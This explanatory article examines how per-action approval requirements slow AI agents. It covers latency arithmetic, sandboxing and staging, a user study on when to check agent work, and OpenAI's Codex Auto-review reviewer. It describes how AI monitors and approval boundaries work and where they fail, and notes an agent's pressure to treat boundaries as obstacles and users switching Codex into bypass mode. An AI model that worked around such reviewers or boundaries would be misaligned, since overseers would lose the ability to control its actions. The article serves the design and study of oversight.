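# Which tasks become impractical when every AI agent action needs outside approval

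## What an approval requirement is and how it costs time

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that carries out a task by taking actions in an environment such as a web browser, a company's code, a bank account or a road. Unlike a chatbot that only answers a question, an agent that books a flight changes an airline's records and somebody's bank balance. Any change an agent makes outside its own reasoning is a *side effect*. Examples include writing a file, sending a message, spending money and moving a vehicle.

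Agents make mistakes, and hostile text on a web page can redirect them, an attack called prompt injection. Many developers therefore add a check between the agent choosing an action and taking it. Under the strictest version, *strict approval*, an approver outside the agent must accept each side effect before it happens. The approver then has a chance to stop an error before it does damage, but the agent has to wait for each decision, and the delay makes some tasks not worth doing.

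### From request to answer

Suppose a shopper asks a browser agent to buy a plain T-shirt. The agent opens a clothing shop's site, compares the listings and chooses one. It doesn't need approval for this because it has only read pages. Adding the shirt to the cart changes something on the shop's side, so under strict approval the agent must first send a request describing the action and wait for an answer. The request may sit on the screen for ten minutes while the shopper is in another room. The shopper then comes back, reads it, and clicks yes after a few seconds' thought. The *approval latency* is the total time from the request to the click, including the time before the shopper saw it. The agent adds the shirt, then has to stop for approval again at the delivery form and at payment.

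Google's Chrome browser has an agent for errands like this one, and it interrupts the shopper much less often because it divides the checking among a separate AI model, fixed rules and the shopper. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how the separate model compares every proposed action with the user's goal and vetoes those that do not fit. That model receives only a description of the action, never the raw web page, so hostile text on the page cannot reach it directly. One of the fixed rules allows the agent to use a web address generated by its own model only if it is a known public address. At sensitive steps, such as completing a purchase or sending a message, the agent tries to pause for the shopper's permission or leaves the last click to the shopper.

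A fixed rule takes almost no time to apply, but it covers only the cases its author foresaw. In *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), a separate reviewing model added 1.57 seconds to each step, on top of the agent's own 3.75 seconds. An older guard model took 0.15 seconds but gave no reason for its verdict that a person could use afterwards. People are slower even when they are paying attention. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports human intervention times of 23.9 and 13.8 seconds from a user study. Those figures cover interventions in general rather than yes-or-no answers, so they give an order of magnitude at best. Once the person leaves the screen, the wait has no natural upper limit.

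Developers usually run fast automatic checks before asking a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an arrangement in which one set of rules blocks dangerous actions, a second set allows low-risk actions, and only the rest go to a person. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system for running scientific workflows. Its agent may read freely and edit files in the user's own project folders, but it needs the user's approval to write anywhere else in the home directory or to submit any workflow. The designers required approval for writes outside the project folders because an unapproved write there could change the agent's own permission settings.

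The edits inside the project folder run on a *standing permission*, an approval that somebody gives once, in advance, for all actions within stated limits. A rule replaces the person as approver, and the agent still stops before any edit outside the limits. A *bypass mode* removes the check altogether, so the agent acts without asking anyone. People probably confuse the two because the prompts go away in both cases.

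### What the approver is asked to judge

Approval can be required for each action, for a whole plan, or for a finished result. Approval of each action is the most common in practice. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed 15 systems that pause for approval and found that most do so for every command or every call to an outside service.

Besides causing delay, judging actions one at a time can miss harm that results from several steps combined. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that investigates a server outage. It reads log files that happen to contain a secret key, summarises them, and drafts a message to the team's chat channel. Each step looks reasonable, and the leak is apparent only when the steps are viewed together. The researchers built 45 test workflows with dangers of this sort. Adapters that imitated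 existing defences stopped 14 before the harm took effect, while the researchers' own system, which checks the task as a whole, stopped all 45. They designed the test around the failure their system addresses, which favours it in the comparison, but the server example doesn't depend on the test results.

Approving a plan requires one wait at the start, but the approver accepts actions whose details nobody knows yet. The approver can tell little from a plan to "fix the failing tests" about which files will change. Approving a finished result also requires one wait, and the approver can see exactly what changes are proposed. This satisfies strict approval only if the changes stay somewhere harmless until they are approved. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists review after execution as a common pattern, in which the agent acts first and a person inspects the outcome. That may be good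 enough for a file on a private copy, but a payment will already have been made by the time anyone reviews it.

How often an agent must ask is a choice its developers make, and a capable agent can be on a short lead. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user, and they sort it into five levels by what the user does:

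1. As an operator, the user makes the plans and decisions, and the agent helps on demand.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any point.
3. As a consultant, the user gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it hits an obstacle it cannot resolve or needs a signature on a consequential action.
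5. As an observer, the user can watch the logs and press an emergency stop.

Strict approval leaves an agent with considerably less autonomy than level 4, though the name of level 4 can suggest they are the same. A level-4 user approves only a few consequential actions, while strict approval covers every side effect.

Few products on the market are so strict. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used public information to document 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Command-line agents for developers asked for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files and running commands. Browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as logging in and paying, if they asked at all, and one of them, Perplexity's Comet, worked on its own once it had its instructions. On several business platforms, people configured an agent carefully,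 and events such as an incoming email then triggered it to run with nobody involved.

### The arithmetic of waiting

Let *W* be the time the agent spends working, *n* the number of requests it makes, and *L* the mean approval latency. If the agent sits idle while each request is open, the task takes

total time = *W* + *nL*.

If an agent has two hours of work and makes 60 approval requests, waiting 20 seconds for each answer adds 20 minutes, so the task takes 2 hours 20 minutes. Waiting ten minutes for each answer adds ten hours, so the same task takes the same agent 12 hours.

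| Mean approval latency | Total time | Share spent waiting | Total if the agent works twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 seconds (a reviewing model) | 2 h 2 min | 1% | 1 h 2 min |
| 20 seconds | 2 h 20 min | 14% | 1 h 20 min |
| 2 minutes | 4 h | 50% | 3 h |
| 10 minutes | 12 h | 83% | 11 h |

The break-even latency is *W*/*n*, here two minutes. Above that, the agent spends more time waiting than working. As the last column shows, a better model that halves the working time nearly halves the total when a machine approves, but saves only one hour out of twelve when a slow person does. As agents get faster, approval therefore accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay.

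A mean can also mislead when people and machines share the approving. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) models this algebraically for financial cases, without measurements. In a version adapted to single requests, a machine approver takes time *m* on every request and passes a share *q* of them to a person, who takes a further time *h*. The mean wait per request is then *L* = *m* + *qh*. If *m* is 1.57 seconds, *q* is one in twenty and *h* is ten minutes, the 60 requests involve about 32 minutes of waiting, and 30 of those minutes come from the three requests that reach a person. Speeding up the machine would save very little time, so the way to reduce the wait is to send fewer requests to people or get people to answer sooner.

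### Five conditions that make a task impractical

A task can be delayed and still be practical. For example, a report that arrives at noon instead of ten o'clock is usually still useful. Requiring approval for every action makes a task impractical when at least one of five conditions holds.

1. The deadline is shorter than *L*. One request is enough here. An agent that holds a spoken conversation has a second or so before the silence becomes awkward, and no person can review its sentences in that time.

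2. The waiting, *nL*, dwarfs the work, *W*. This happens most easily to quick agents that take many small steps. The agent in *SAFETY SENTRY* needed 3.75 seconds per step, so a 20-second approval at every step would make it wait more than five times as long as it worked. At some point the user would do better to do the job by hand.

3. Requests exceed the approver's capacity. The *approval load* is the number of requests in a given time multiplied by the time each takes to judge. If judging takes the full 20 seconds, the agent in the worked example uses 20 of its approver's minutes in every 140, and seven such agents use all of them. An eighth only makes the others wait longer, and where requests keep arriving regardless of the answers, the queue grows without limit. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred.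 At 20 seconds each, that is under two minutes of attention against 2 hours 47 minutes, before any allowance for *approval fatigue*, the decline in scrutiny as requests pile up.

4. The approver is absent. A request sent at eleven at night and answered at seven has a latency of eight hours, and every later step waits behind it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises designers to decide beforehand what happens when no answer comes: notify again, fall back on a safe default, or abort. Under strict approval the default can only be one that changes nothing.

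5. The next step depends on the result of the last, so the agent cannot batch its requests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends presenting five file writes together instead of one by one. In the worked example, batches of five would turn 60 ten-minute waits into 12 and bring the total down from 12 hours to four, provided that a batch takes no longer to answer than a single request. But an agent hunting for a bug runs a test, reads the error and only then knows which edit to propose. It has no batch to offer.

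The fifth condition causes harm through the second, by keeping *n* high. The fourth can ruin a task that needs only one approval, no matter how patient the user is.

### Staging: working ahead of the answer

A developer can avoid much of the wait by letting the agent make its changes provisionally. The agent works in a *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment from which changes cannot reach anything outside, or it prepares drafts that somebody releases later. Writing a file in a sandbox is still a side effect, so the arrangement relies on a standing permission for everything inside the sandbox. Applying changes outside it requires a fresh approval. If all 60 changes in the worked example can wait for one decision at the end, and that decision takes ten minutes, the whole task takes 2 hours 10 minutes.

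In the system that Chen and colleagues built, file changes go into a shadow copy of the workspace. When the agent reads a file, it sees its own provisional version, so it can keep working as though the changes were real. Messages and other outward actions go into an outbox. At the end, the system checks the whole task, then either makes the file changes permanent and releases the outbox or discards everything. In their 45 workflows, with every request approved and an average of one approval event per workflow, mean task time rose from 25.55 to 31.35 seconds. This increase understates the wait for approval, because runs under the system were about a quarter shorter than ordinary ones when the wait is excluded. That implies approval took some 12 or 13 seconds per task. The delay is small, but it would be large if the approver took ten minutes to approve a half-minute task.

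Staging also leaves the approver with one large bundle to review instead of many small questions. A refusal at the end can waste hours of work that an early refusal would have prevented.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts effects by whether a system can postpone them and whether it can undo them. Its example is an agent that books a holiday. Changes to local files can wait in a buffer. The system makes the flight, hotel and car reservations at once, because the agent needs real confirmations to continue. If a later step fails, the system cancels them, though the hotel may charge a fee. The confirmation email can't be undone, so the system holds it back until everything else has settled. Bank transfers and physical actions belong in the same class as the email.

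The reservations are a problem under strict approval because the hotel sees the booking as soon as the agent sends it. The agent needs permission to make a booking even if it can cancel it later. The ability to undo actions is also rare: *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that run continuously, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Holding the email for approval doesn't delay the agent when sending it is the last step, but if the agent needs the recipient's reply to continue, it waits the full latency. A car cannot make a turn provisionally either. Staging therefore helps most with digital work whose consequences the agent can observe inside the sandbox, and least where the agent has to learn how the outside world responds.

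### How much delay deployed agents tolerate

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available evidence on time limits. Between April and November 2025, the study surveyed and interviewed people who build agents. Of 306 survey responses, 86 concerned systems in production or in a pilot, and 53 of those answered the latency question. Of these 53, 66 per cent allowed minutes or longer for a response, and 17 per cent had set no limit. Of 20 separate interview cases, only five needed a real-time response, including two voice systems. The other 15 could run in the background, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches.

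Builders explained that a person would take far longer than the agent. Nurses who examine insurance details and engineers who respond to incident alerts do this work alongside their main jobs. The builders said an agent that needs five minutes was still more than ten times as fast as handing the task to a colleague. Only about 15 per cent of those who answered a further question called latency a critical obstacle to deployment.

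Pan and colleagues recruited their sample through their own professional networks and events tied largely to Berkeley, the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, and the data are now more than a year old. The survey also counted only deployed systems, 68 per cent of which ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Tasks that cannot tolerate such interruptions would be scarce in the sample, whatever the demand for them. Still, a two-thirds majority is hard to explain by sampling alone. Most deployments are not time-critical, so approval will seldom come too late for them.

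That conclusion covers only the first of the five conditions, because the figures of 66 and 17 per cent concern the longest acceptable delay from the start of a task to its result, not the delay at each action. If users will wait five minutes for a result, there is time for at most fifteen 20-second approvals, even if the agent's own work takes no time.

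## How often to check a multi-step computer task: a 48-person experiment

The total *W* + *nL* includes the time approvals take but not the time they can save. If a shopping agent picks the wrong item at its second step and nobody looks until the twelfth, the user has to find the mistake and the agent may have to redo eleven steps. A few seconds' attention after the second step would have avoided this. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) works out where to put the checks in a multi-step task if the only aim is to finish it correctly in the least time, then tests the answer on 48 people. Unlike strict approval, these checks come after the agent has acted.

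### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

The team began with eight people and three existing agents: Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use. In 45 minutes, each participant supervised five tasks: planning a trip, filling an online cart with pizza ingredients, turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image, and playing the cooking game *Overcooked*. They checked every step of the first task and only the finished result of the other four.

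Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. One complained that by then the agent had drifted so far from the request that the run was a waste of time. ChatGPT Agent lets its user take over at any moment, but six participants said this left them unsure when to look. They didn't want to look all the time either. One said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself."

Most of the eight participants dealt with errors in the same way. They judged whether the result so far was right (*confirmation*). If it was wrong, they went through the history from the beginning to find the first bad step (*diagnosis*), told the agent what it should have done (*correction*), and waited while it reran that step and the later ones (*redo*). Eight people are too few to show how common this pattern is, but it let the researchers divide supervision into parts they could time.

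### How the scheduling model works

Suppose a task has *N* steps, and the agent gets each step right with probability *p* if all earlier steps are right. After one error, all later steps are wrong too, until the user steps in. A user who checks can always tell whether the work is right.

Let *c* be the time one check takes, *d* the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, and *r* the time the agent needs to redo one step. The user knows that everything up to step *i* is right, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time from here to the end of the task then has three parts:

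- the time for the check itself;
- if every step since *i* is right, the best expected time from step *j* onward;
- if not, for each step *m* that could be the first wrong one, the time to inspect the steps up to *m*, redo steps *m* to *j*, and carry on from step *m* − 1, the last one now known to be right. Each of these cases counts in proportion to its probability.

In symbols:

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *P*(*i*, *j*) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *F*(*i*, *m*) × [(*m* − *i*)*d* + (*j* − *m* + 1)*r* + *V*(*m* − 1)]

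The sum runs over *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. *P*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that steps *i* + 1 to *j* all succeed, and *F*(*i*, *m*) is the probability that the first error since *i* falls on step *m*. *V*(*i*) is the smallest value of *T*(*i*, *j*) over all possible next checks. *V*(*N*) is zero because no work remains.

The published version lets *c*, *d* and *r* vary from step to step. It leaves out the time the user spends explaining a correction, because the user has to correct every error eventually, whatever the schedule.

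*Dynamic programming* solves the recursion backwards. It finds the best plan from the last step, uses that to find the best plan from the step before, and so on to the start. It solves each smaller problem only once, so a computer doesn't have to try every combination of checks.

### A five-step example

In the paper's example, the five steps succeed with probabilities 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and *c*, *d* and *r* all equal one unit of time. A later error takes longer to find but leaves less to redo. With these values the two effects cancel, so a failed check after step *j* always adds *j* − *i* + 1 units of time to the check itself.

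The calculation works backward from the last step. If the user knows that the first four steps are right, only a check after step 5 remains. That check takes one unit, and 15% of the time it reveals an error, which adds two units and puts the user back in the same position. The expected total is therefore *V*(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + *V*(4)), which gives 1.53. From step 3, checking after both remaining steps takes an expected 3.06 units, while checking only after step 5 takes 2.39. Waiting until step 5 is also best from step 2, where it takes an expected 3.22 units.

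At the start of the task the choice looks like this, with later checks placed as well as possible in each case:

| First check after step | Expected time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.77 |
| 2 | **7.51** |
| 3 | 8.00 |
| 4 | 8.81 |
| 5 | 9.49 |

The best schedule therefore has checks after steps 2 and 5. The first two steps are the shaky ones. Both succeed only 49% of the time, so a check there finds an error slightly more often than not, before the agent has built three more steps on it. The last three all succeed 65% of the time, and splitting them up would cost more than it saved. Checking after every step would take 8.96 units and checking only at the end, even after a correction, would take 9.68. (All these figures leave out the first run of the five steps, which takes the same time under any schedule.)

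The schedule also depends on what the user finds. If the first check shows that step 1 was right and step 2 wrong, the next check moves to step 3, though this is only slightly better than checking at step 2 again (5.48 units against 5.50).

### Fewer errors, fewer checks

Small changes in reliability per step make a large difference over a long task. An agent that gets each step right with probability 0.9 finishes 30 steps without an error only 4% of the time. This rises to 74% at a probability of 0.99 and 97% at 0.999.

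Zhou and colleagues varied *p* for a 16-step image-editing task. At 0.70 or below, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step. The best number of checks fell quickly once *p* passed 0.80, and at 0.99 a single check at the end was best. The best schedule also depends on the number of steps. For a 30-step task at *p* = 0.99, their image-editing timings (10 seconds for a check, 3 to inspect a step, 10 to redo one) imply that adding a check halfway cuts the expected time for checking and repair from 73 seconds to 54, but at 0.999 the same check raises it from 16 seconds to 23.

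*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for how often to check longer tasks when a failed check means the agent must redo every step since the last check. The best number of steps between checks is roughly √(c/p), where c is the work one check takes, measured in steps, and p is the error rate per step. An agent that makes a tenth as many errors should therefore go about three times as long between checks. The researchers tested this on a chain of sums with very large numbers, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 4.9% of steps wrong. When a check took as much work as 1, 4 or 16 steps, the intervals that required the least total work, of those tested, were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as the researchers had predicted. A program did the checking and made no mistakes, so the result supports the formula but doesn't show how human checkers would do.

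The figures for whole tasks also assume that errors occur independently, for which the evidence is mixed. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted results on a set of research-engineering tasks well. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 runs by ten models. One of them, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If errors were independent, it would succeed on 33% of tasks four times as long, but its actual rate was 22%. The average over all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, a much smaller drop than the same calculation predicts. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats independent errors only as a useful starting assumption.

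If one mistake tends to derail the agent completely, a check soon after it is more useful, provided someone can guess where the mistake will happen. If the agent corrects its own mistakes, the user has less reason to check.

### The main experiment

The researchers built a simulated agent for the main study so that every participant would see the same errors and delays. The 48 participants came from a university community, and most used AI models weekly or daily. Each supervised the agent twice in each of three domains, once with checks where the model put them and once with a check only at the end. The two versions of a task had different content but an error at the same place, and the researchers varied their order. A seventh run contained no error, to keep participants from expecting one every time.

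When participants found a bad step, they marked it and the agent redid everything from that step. The errors imitated ones real agents had made, such as failing to replace an out-of-stock item.

| Domain | Steps | Assumed success per step | Time to run a step | Time saved by intermediate checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 20 s | 47.6 s (17.4%) |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 10 s | 17.4 s (7.5%) |
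| *Overcooked* | 16 | 93% | 10 s | 49.0 s (15.6%) |

Mean completion time fell from 264.7 seconds to 228.9, a reduction of 13.54%. People spent more time checking in total, but each check was 38% shorter because they had only the latest steps to consider. Diagnosing errors took 17% less time, and redoing steps took 22% less. Nearly all the benefit came from tasks with early errors, which took about 29% less time. Tasks with errors in the middle took about 2% less, and tasks with late errors took 4.5% longer because of the extra checks.

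When asked which arrangement they preferred, 39 of the 48 participants (81%) chose intermediate checks and seven chose a check at the end. About 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their work, perhaps because there were only a handful and they came when there was probably something to find.

The 13.54% saving is probably too high an estimate for everyday use. Every run in the comparison contained an error, but the researchers' own success rates imply that about a third of runs in each domain would contain none, and an intermediate check on an error-free run only adds time. The redo rule also favours early checks, because the simulated agent had to repeat every step after an error, whereas a real shopping agent can often replace one wrong item and leave the rest of the cart alone. However, a real run may contain several errors, in which case early checks would save more than they did here.

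The assumed success rates are old as well. The researchers took them from trial runs and compared them with benchmark results from the period of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, when agents completed about 30% of multi-step tasks. If an agent made far fewer errors on such short tasks, an intermediate check would find little, and under the researchers' model it would then be best to check at the end. The method stays useful longer than the percentage does, because anyone can solve the model again with a current error rate.

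### Would checking every step have been worse?

The experiment had no group that checked every step, so it did not directly measure the burden of strict approval. The researchers simulated schedules of randomly placed checks, from a single check to one per step, with 5,000 runs of each. Expected time followed a U shape because too few checks led to a lot of redone work and too many took up the user's time. The researchers' own schedule did slightly better than the best random one in all three domains.

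Whether checking every step is slower than checking less often depends on how long a single-step check takes. At 10 seconds per check, the model predicts 147 seconds of checking and repair for the 12-step image-editing task if the user checks every step, 116 if the user checks only at the end, and 80 with three evenly spaced checks. But judging one action should be quicker than judging four, as the experiment's 38% drop suggests. If a single-step check takes only 3 seconds, the same as inspecting a step during diagnosis, the total for checking every step falls to 55 seconds, the lowest of any schedule. Checking every step may well be fastest when the agent is this unreliable and the user never looks away.

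The participants were sitting in front of the screen, though, so they answered almost at once. If each check meant waiting ten minutes for someone to come back, an extra check in the image-editing task would add 600 seconds and save well under 100, so the quickest schedule would be a single check at the end.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) provides some evidence on closer supervision. The study had 248 people work with an agent on six everyday tasks, including flight bookings and card payments, and varied whether they took part in the planning and in the step-by-step execution. Taking part helped users fix poor plans and mistakes in execution. But it was also mentally demanding and made them less confident in their decisions, and in some tasks users made the plan worse. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is now outdated, so its error rate is a poor guide to current systems,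 but the strain on users may not have changed as much.

A more serious weakness of the scheduling model is that it assumes a perfect checker. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, a browser agent that shows its plan, its actions and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and people and agent together got it wrong in ten of 12 attempts. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a cart and believed it, but the cart held two. In a later test, a redesigned display helped another 12 people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident than before.

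Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, found a similar problem when 48 people used four ways of supervising an agent on live websites. The method of supervision more reliably affected how often people encountered problematic actions than whether they corrected the ones they could see.

When a check misses an error, the error carries into later steps, and the user has still spent time checking. More checks may not help much, since the user may overlook the same error again.

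### Adding the cost of irreversible steps

The model measures only time. It therefore treats an email sent to the wrong person like a misplaced object in an image, counting only the time needed to find the step and run it again. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest including money and risk in the cost of redoing a step, and requiring checks before high-stakes actions.

In the five-step example, even a small harm would change the schedule. Suppose step 5 sends a payment, and a payment based on an earlier mistake does harm equal to *H* units of the user's time. With checks after steps 2 and 5, the agent makes an average of 0.29 such payments per task, because errors at steps 3 and 4 go unnoticed until the money has gone. Another check after step 4 prevents these payments and adds 0.43 units of expected time. The extra check is worthwhile if *H* exceeds about 1.5, the time taken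 by one and a half checks, and almost any wrong payment would do more harm than that.

That extra check still can't catch an error in the payment step itself, such as a wrong amount, and in the example that step goes wrong 15% of the time. Catching those errors requires strict approval for that one step out of five. The other four can keep a schedule that minimises time, with the last check moved to just before the payment.

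Designers and users seem to favour this division. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's usual scope, and lighter checks for low-risk browsing. Magentic-UI already asks before irreversible actions. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 computer science students, participants cared more about whether an action could be undone than about how much was at stake. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the major agent platforms have independently settled on pausing before consequential actions, but adds that approval fatigue is already straining the approval of individual actions.

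As agents become more reliable, the case for these approvals weakens much more slowly than the case for routine checks. If the agent gets one payment in a thousand wrong, and an attentive user needs ten seconds to approve each payment, approval is worthwhile whenever preventing a mistake is worth more than 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours, of the user's time. Sending a month's rent to a stranger is well above that threshold, though a mistaken grocery order is below it.

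## Long coding runs at OpenAI: 720 requests in 10,000 actions

The people in Zhou and colleagues' experiment sat at a screen and supervised tasks of at most 16 steps, but a programmer may want a coding agent to take thousands of steps overnight on a large job. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports how often OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, needed permission when used inside the company, and how often it still had to stop for a person once a separate AI model did the approving.

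### What Codex may do without asking

Codex runs commands on the programmer's own computer. By default, the operating system launches each command in a sandbox, with reduced permissions that also apply to any program the command starts. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex can read files almost anywhere on the machine but can write only in the folder where the user started it, and that it has no internet access unless the user allows it.

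Codex has standing permission to act within those limits. It has to ask when a command needs wider permissions, when the sandbox blocks a network connection, or when an edit falls outside the permitted folders. Many of these requests are mundane. Trębacz and colleagues mention simple Python scripts and ordinary network calls.

The folder Codex is permitted to edit usually holds the user's real project, not a copy. OpenAI considered a disposable virtual desktop for the Windows version but rejected it, partly because Codex has to work with the user's actual files and tools. The sandbox limits how far a mistake can spread, but a bad edit inside the folder still changes the project immediately.

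When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Codex had no sandbox for Windows. Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, including those that only read files, or turn on Full Access, a mode in which Codex runs everything without restriction.

### The attention that 10,000 actions would take

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate OpenAI's internal use with a snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person under manual approval, but they went instead to an automated reviewer called Auto-review, which approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

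Stops fell from 720 to three, a factor of 240, which the researchers describe as "roughly 200x". They warn that the ratios depend on the kind of work and the sandbox setup, so another company's numbers could be quite different.

If a person needs 30 seconds to read and answer each request, the attention required is as follows:

| Arrangement | Requests to a person | Attention needed |
|---|---|---|
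| Approval of every action | 10,000 | 83 hours |
| Strict approval, if half the actions in the sandbox only read | 5,360 | 45 hours |
| Sandbox, with a person approving at the boundary | 720 | 6 hours |
| Sandbox, with Auto-review at the boundary | 3 | 1.5 minutes |

Strict approval would take somewhere between six and 83 hours. There would be more than 720 requests, because Codex would also have to ask about its edits inside the sandbox, but fewer than 10,000, because coding agents do a lot of reading, which needs no approval. Trębacz and colleagues don't give the split between reads and other actions, and the half used in the table is only an illustration. Some of the 720 requests may also be for reads, such as fetching a web page, but edits inside the sandbox probably far outnumber those.

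It can also be hard to tell from a command whether it only reads data. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a build command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because a separate file determines what it does. An approver who can't be sure has to treat such a command as a change, which pushes the total towards 83 hours.

The sandbox saves most of the hours, cutting the total from 83 to six, so Auto-review can save at most six more. Auto-review still matters because even 720 interruptions are enough to ruin an unattended run.

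### Why an overnight run would stop within minutes

If Codex takes an action every ten seconds and makes requests at the snapshot's average rate, it needs permission once every 14 actions, or about every two minutes and twenty seconds. A programmer who starts a job at 11:00 p.m. and goes to bed will probably find in the morning that it stopped before 11:05. At three stops per 10,000 actions, the average run between stops is just over nine hours. Real requests no doubt come in clusters, so individual runs would vary a lot, but not enough to erase the difference between two minutes and nine hours.

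Even a programmer who stayed at the desk could keep only five such agents going at 30 seconds per answer, and a sixth would create a queue. If every action needed approval, the same person couldn't keep up with two.

Trębacz and colleagues report that the default restrictions "often make long-running background sessions impossible", and that frustrated users weaken security in response. Some switch to Full Access. Others, tired of the prompts or lacking the expertise, approve commands they don't fully understand. Users also write rules that let whole categories of commands run outside the sandbox. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a "sizable minority" allowed every command beginning with the word "python". One settings file permanently allowed a command that starts another Codex session in bypass mode.

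OpenAI had just released Auto-review when it published this, so it had a reason to emphasize the drawbacks of manual approval. It also doesn't say how large the minority was. The settings files are still better evidence than a survey would be, because they record what people did when the prompts interrupted their work. These users were OpenAI's own staff, and the pressure to loosen the rule came from them rather than from a rival.

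### Fewer requests from a better boundary

A programmer can also reduce the number of requests by choosing more carefully what the sandbox allows. If a harmless test command triggers 40 requests a day and each takes 30 seconds to review, one rule allowing that command saves 20 minutes a day. The programmer also decides once, with time to think, instead of 40 times in the middle of other work.

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company configures Codex for its own staff. The configuration lets Codex write to an additional, known development folder. It allows connections to expected web domains, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Commands that only display pull requests or inspect server state can run outside the sandbox without a prompt. Administrators can enforce settings that users cannot override, and the published example excludes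 Full Access.

A Codex rule matches the opening words of a command, so those words determine how much it allows. A rule that begins with "cargo test" lets a programmer run a Rust project's tests. One that begins with "python" allows any Python program, which comes close to bypass mode. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation therefore recommends narrow rules and a few extra writable folders, and advises users to fix the boundary first if the reviewer keeps receiving routine requests. Even a narrow rule relies on the command doing what its name suggests, as Wu and colleagues' build command shows.

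A user can also tell Codex never to ask for approval. If the sandbox stays on, Codex then works without waiting but cannot do anything outside the sandbox. This setting suits a job whose files and tools are all in one folder, but a job that needs to download something halfway through would fail.

### How Auto-review replaces the person

OpenAI describes Auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant." The agent works in the same sandbox as before and has to make the same requests, but these now go to a separate Codex agent that does nothing but judge them. In the April version, this reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting.

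The reviewer receives the exact action and a shortened record of the session, which includes the user's messages and the results of earlier commands but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It considers what the user asked for, the company's security policy and the harm the action might do. A risky action can pass if the user explicitly requested it.

Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer is separate from the main agent because OpenAI optimises the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat a boundary as another obstacle. The reviewer has no incentive to finish the task. But both come from the same developer, so they could share some blind spots.

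When the reviewer refuses an action, it tells Codex why. Codex is also told to find a materially safer method or ask the user, and not to seek the same result by a workaround. The system halts Codex's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one retry of the exact action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can refuse it again if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of refusal.

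*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, examined a July 2026 version of Codex. That version also blocks an action if the reviewer runs out of time or returns an answer in the wrong format. This meets the requirement that nothing should change when an approver does not respond.

A separate party must still approve actions at the boundary, but nearly all the waiting for humans is gone. Full Access would have let all 720 actions through unchecked.

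OpenAI's May 2026 documentation lists the user as the default approver and Auto-review as an option. The user must still approve each application that Codex operates on their computer. Inside OpenAI, though, sessions with Auto-review accounted for most of the text that the desktop version of Codex processed by the end of April. OpenAI also lists Auto-review among its controls for persistent agents, which keep running for long periods. In November, *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) still described file and network limits as under the user's control.

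### The reviewer's own delay and cost

Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that Auto-review is slower than Full Access. They say OpenAI monitors the added latency but give no figure for it.

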